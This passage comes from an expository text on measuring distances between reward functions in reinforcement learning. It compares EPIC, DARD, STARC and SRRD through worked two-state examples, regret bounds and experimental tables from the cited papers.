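| Adversarial method, state and action | 0.776 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the four learned rewards, those with a small distance from the true reward also produced good policies, even after the wall moved. The state-only reward did poorly, although Fu, Luo and Levine reported that such rewards transferred in this kind of maze.

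Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward, Mirage, to produce a misleadingly small distance. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than the reward at the real goal. A randomly moving agent rarely gets there, so the distance measured with random movement is smaller than for any of the learned rewards, even though a policy trained on Mirage does terribly. With coverage from an expert's runs, the distance is even smaller, at 0.00005. A test that only compares rewards' outputs can't detect errors in places it doesn't cover. A mixture of expert and random movement often gets around the wall and then wanders, so the distance rises to 0.397.

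### Rewards for steps that cannot happen

EPIC also depends on the rewards assigned to impossible steps, which is a problem when a reward is learned from data. A household robot can't teleport across the room, so its training data contain nothing about the reward for doing so, and the learned model's output for that step is arbitrary.

Wulfe and colleagues tested a reward that equals the shaped true reward for every possible step and is random noise for impossible ones. In their navigation task, a policy trained on this reward did as well as one trained on the shaped reward. But the partly random reward's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64, close to the 0.71 of an unrelated reward.

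Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, changes the standard form so that it mostly uses steps the agent could take:

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[ γR(s′,U,Z) − R(s,U,Y) − γR(Y,U,Z) ]

Here Y is a state the agent might reach by taking a random action in s, and Z is one it might reach from s′. Shaping still cancels, and the final step is the same correlation as before. The method needs the transition law, or a learned model of it, and assumes the law will stay roughly the same when someone uses the reward.

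The table compares the two distances for learned rewards in the navigation task and in a simulated robot arm's reaching task, again with coverage from random actions. It also gives the returns of policies trained on each reward. Policies trained on the true reward collected 9.6 in the navigation task and 82.4 in the reaching task.

| Task | Reward learned from | EPIC | DARD | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
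| Navigation | Reward labels | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Navigation | Comparisons | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Robot arm | Reward labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Robot arm | Comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC rates both navigation rewards as nearly unrelated to the true reward, although they trained good policies, and it ranks the two robot-arm rewards in the wrong order. DARD ranks the rewards correctly in both tasks, but its distances can't be read as a measure of lost return. A reward at distance 0.110 led to good performance in the navigation task, while one at 0.064 led to less than half the best return in the robot-arm task.

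Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD works poorly when all the steps available from a state have nearly the same reward, as happens with very short time steps, because noise in the learned reward then outweighs the real differences. The last term in DARD's formula can also involve impossible steps, since it pairs a state reachable from s with one reachable from s′. If an agent stays in A, for example, both states could be B, and the term then includes the reward for choosing "move" in B and landing in B.

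### Measuring the ranking of policies

EPIC and DARD both remove potential shaping, but they leave successor redistribution in place. In a fixed environment, both kinds of change leave the ranking of policies the same. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that removes both. The name stands for Standardised Reward Comparison, and each member of the family has three steps:

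1. Convert each reward to a standard form that is the same for any two rewards differing only by shaping and successor redistribution.
2. Divide the result by its size, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

The simplest standard form, value-adjusted levelling, uses the value function of any fixed policy π:

c(R)(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s′) + γV_π(s′) − V_π(s) | s,a ]

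The advantage of action a in state s is the expected return from taking a once and then following π, minus the expected return from following π from the start. Shaping lowers both returns by Φ(s), so the difference stays the same. Successor redistribution doesn't change the advantage either, because the advantage averages over the next state.

If the policy π chooses actions at random in the two-state world, its values under the plain reward are 0.75 in A and 0.25 in B. Under the shaped reward, they are 0.75 in A and 2.25 in B.

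| Step | Plain reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 + 0.375 − 0.75 = 0.625 | 1 + 0.375 − 0.75 = 0.625 |
| Move from A to B | 0 + 0.125 − 0.75 = −0.625 | −1 + 1.125 − 0.75 = −0.625 |
| Stay in B | 0 + 0.125 − 0.25 = −0.125 | 1 + 1.125 − 2.25 = −0.125 |
| Move from B to A | 0 + 0.375 − 0.25 = 0.125 | 2 + 0.375 − 2.25 = 0.125 |

The standard forms are identical, so the distance is 0. They also match EPIC's numbers for these steps, because a random agent in this world is equally likely to be in either state next. Dividing the rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 by their size turns them into opposite rewards of size 1, which are 2 apart in straight-line distance, the largest value possible.

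Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. They also bound the regret from both sides. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of π under R₁, and J₂(π) for its return under R₂. Suppose someone switches from π₁ to π₂ because π₂ is at least as good under R₂. If R₁ is the true reward, the loss satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁,R₂)

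where the maximum and minimum run over all policies. Conversely, some such switch loses at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁,R₂). The positive constants U and L depend on the environment and on the chosen distance, but not on the rewards. A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, relative to the range of returns on offer. EPIC's original bound covers only optimal policies, and Wulfe and colleagues gave no regret bound for DARD.

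These bounds have a geometric explanation. A policy's return is the sum of each step's reward times the discounted number of times the policy takes that step. If we treat these counts as the coordinates of a point, each reward is a direction, and better policies lie further along it. When two rewards have close directions, a policy change that increases return under one can't reduce return under the other by much. Every STARC distance is within constant factors of the angle between the two directions, once we remove the parts of each reward that don't affect how policies compare.

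Any other distance with bounds of both kinds must also agree with STARC up to constant factors. Skalse and colleagues conclude that theirs is essentially a complete answer to how to measure the difference between rewards. That seems too strong as practical advice, because constant factors can matter a great deal, as their own experiments show. They generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and measured how closely each of 223 measures followed the regret of optimal policies across 49,152 pairs of rewards:

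| Standard form | How size and distance are measured | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Straight line | 0.778 |
| DARD | Straight line | 0.782 |
| Value-adjusted levelling | Straight line | 0.856 |
| Value-adjusted levelling | Sum of absolute differences | 0.873 |
| EPIC | Largest single difference | 0.052 |

Based on the squared correlations, a straight-line relationship explains about 61% of the variation in regret for EPIC and 76% for the best version of value-adjusted levelling in the table. The choice of how to measure size and distance can matter more than the choice of standard form. EPIC is almost useless for predicting regret in the last row, which weights steps when measuring size but not distance.

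Larger environments bring estimation error. In the robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated distances from the true reward by sampling:

| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| Extra reward for approaching a second, less important target | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| Opposite reward | 1.71 |

The estimates rank the rewards correctly, but the shaped reward should have a distance of 0. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimate adds up absolute errors, which can only increase it. That can't fully explain the results, because the estimate for the opposite reward is below the correct distance of 2. Noise that makes any two rewards look less related than they are would explain both discrepancies, because it pulls every distance towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards. Either way, a researcher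 can't tell from an estimate of 0.9 whether a reward is equivalent to the true one or moderately wrong, so the estimates are useful only for ranking candidates.

### Which environment should count?

STARC depends on the transition law and EPIC does not. Skalse and colleagues find two faults in EPIC.

First, a small EPIC distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the range of available returns, because rewards for impossible steps can hide a real disagreement. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for choosing "stay" in A, another gives −1, and both give 100 for choosing "move" in B and landing in B. That last step never happens, so the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, and their STARC distance is 2. But the shared 100 dominates the correlation, so with uniform coverage the EPIC distance is only 0.011. EPIC's regret bound still holds because it is proportional to the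 size of the reward, which is now about 100. Skalse and colleagues object that this is the wrong comparison, because losing nearly everything an agent could have earned is a large loss, even if it is small next to a reward that nobody can collect.

EPIC can also assign a positive distance to two rewards that always rank policies the same way. Suppose one reward gives 1 when choosing "stay" in A leads to A and 0.5 when it leads to B, while another gives 0.5 and 1 respectively. Both give 0 for everything else. Under either reward, the best plan is to choose "stay" in A as early and as often as possible. The two rewards rank policies identically under every transition law, but their EPIC distance is 0.40.

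The second example is hard to defend, but the first is less clear-cut because impossible steps may become possible. If the world changes so that "move" no longer leaves B, an agent can collect the 100 at every step. The two rewards then have the same optimal policy, which is to go to B and keep choosing "move". For that world, EPIC's small distance is the better guide. Gleave and colleagues chose to include impossible steps for this reason. They also point out that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. If actions have no effect on what happens next, all policies do equally well and the regret is zero for any pair of rewards.

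A distance tied to one environment can miss differences between rewards, as the plain and shaped rewards show. So far, the shaping terms have depended on the next state. Suppose instead that both rewards give each action its value from the first table, regardless of the next state. This changes nothing in the original world, where every action has only one outcome. The STARC distance is therefore still 0, but the EPIC distance is now 0.44.

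If "stay" and "move" then swap effects, the STARC distance rises to 0.86. An agent that starts in A and plans with the shaped reward goes to B and remains there. Under the plain reward it earns 1 in total, but it could have earned 1.33 by going back and forth.

The rewards compatible with a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised expert differ only by shaping and successor redistribution, and STARC removes both. If a method assumes the right expert model and reproduces the expert's policy exactly, the reward it recovers will therefore have a STARC distance of zero from the true reward in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations, so the distance adds no information beyond the match in behaviour. The distance is zero even if λ is wrong, because a wrong λ only rescales the reward.

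A researcher who wants to know whether the reward will transfer to a known environment has to compute the distance under that environment's transition law, as Skalse and colleagues suggest. Value-adjusted levelling needs only sampled transitions from that environment. When the new environment is unknown, EPIC remains the natural choice, provided that the rewards for untested transitions are meaningful.

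### When the sample has gaps

All of these distances become less reliable when the data cover few of the possible steps. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of starting square, action and destination, but an agent that can move only to neighbouring squares will encounter fewer than 400 of them. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that the usual way of estimating EPIC from samples divides by the number of steps expected, so every missing step counts as a reward of zero.

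Missing steps can distort EPIC's standardised rewards. In an example with eight states and one action, the reward is a constant plus random shaping, so EPIC should reduce every version to the same number. It does when the sample is complete, but the standardised reward for one step varies with a standard deviation of 2.84 when about 33% of steps are missing and 7.36 when 77% are missing.

Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, or SRRD, uses more averages, most of which follow the moves in the data:

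C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[ γR(s′,U,S₁) − R(s,U,S₂) − γR(S₃,U,S₄) + γ²R(S₁,U,S₅) − γR(S₂,U,S₆) + γR(S₃,U,S₆) − γ²R(S₄,U,S₅) ]

S₁ stands for states that follow s′, and S₂ for states that follow s. S₃ covers all starting states in the sample, and S₄ the states that follow them. S₅ and S₆ stand for states that follow S₁ and S₂, respectively. The first six terms use only steps from a state to one that can follow it, which are the steps most likely to be in the sample. The last two terms pair states that may never occur together.

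Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper bounds on how much shaping can remain after standardisation. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the relative error is at most M/3Z for SRRD, 2M/3Z for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. The theorem assumes that the sample contains nearly all the steps of the more likely kind.

SRRD's advantage over DARD is less impressive than it looks, because the theorem measures the leftover shaping relative to an upper limit on the standardised reward that grows with the number of terms in the formula. SRRD has eight terms and DARD has four, so SRRD's ratio would be half of DARD's even if the same amount of shaping remained in both.

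The experiments are more persuasive. On 20 × 20 grids, Nyanhongo and colleagues sampled rewards from a true reward and a shaped version of it, so the correct distance between the two was zero. The SRRD distance approached zero with less data than the EPIC or DARD distances. When the agent could move only to adjacent squares, EPIC did almost as badly as a correlation without standardisation.

They also tested the distances on rewards recovered by inverse reinforcement learning. In each of seven domains, including computer games, robot manipulation and hospital records, they took demonstrations from several agents and recovered many rewards from each agent's behaviour. A classifier then had to say which agent a new reward came from, by finding the most similar rewards with known labels. They repeated the test with rewards specified by hand. Averaging their accuracy figures over the domains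 gives:

| Distance used | Rewards recovered from behaviour | Rewards specified by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation without standardisation | 68.4% | 63.9% |
| EPIC | 71.3% | 65.4% |
| DARD | 71.3% | 66.1% |
| SRRD | 74.5% | 70.9% |

SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations of domain and reward type, and significantly more accurate than DARD in 24. Its lead is smaller for recovered rewards, which may differ in ways other than shaping. Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of the comparison because value-adjusted levelling requires estimating a value function, which they consider too close to the computationally intensive policy training that these distances are meant to avoid. However, value-adjusted levelling only requires evaluating one fixed policy, not finding the best one. Without a direct comparison, it is unclear whether a researcher with patchy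 data should prefer SRRD or STARC.

### When nobody knows the true reward

The classification test can be run without knowing the true reward, but it shows only that a recovered reward carries information about who produced the behaviour. The myopic reward λ log π(a|s) would do very well on this test, even though it can be badly wrong about what the expert wants.

These distances can show whether a reward is correct only if the true reward is available for comparison, and Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that it rarely is outside benchmarks. They suggest training a substitute on a large set of human data and comparing other rewards with that. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the substitute is within 0.05 of the truth and a new reward is within 0.10 of the substitute, the new reward is within 0.15 of the truth. Someone still has to establish the 0.05, which means querying the true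 reward at least for a while. That is possible if the true reward can be computed, even if it takes a lot of computation, but not if it exists only as a person's preferences.

They also suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods or from different data. They consider a large group more likely to be correct because several methods arrived at a similar result. This argument is reasonable for random errors, which are unlikely to coincide, but much weaker for non-identifiability. Methods that share an assumption, such as a zero reward for the same reference action, will agree whether or not the assumption is true.

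An observer who trusts the expert model can bound the error in a recovered reward. The true reward is in the compatible set, so it can't be further from the recovered reward than the most distant member of that set. Suppose the expert in the two-state world is entropy-regularised, the observer has recovered the plain reward, and rewards attach to actions. In the original world, every compatible reward has a STARC distance of 0 from the recovered reward. After "stay" and "move" swap effects, the distance to other compatible rewards can approach 1.70, out of a maximum of 2.
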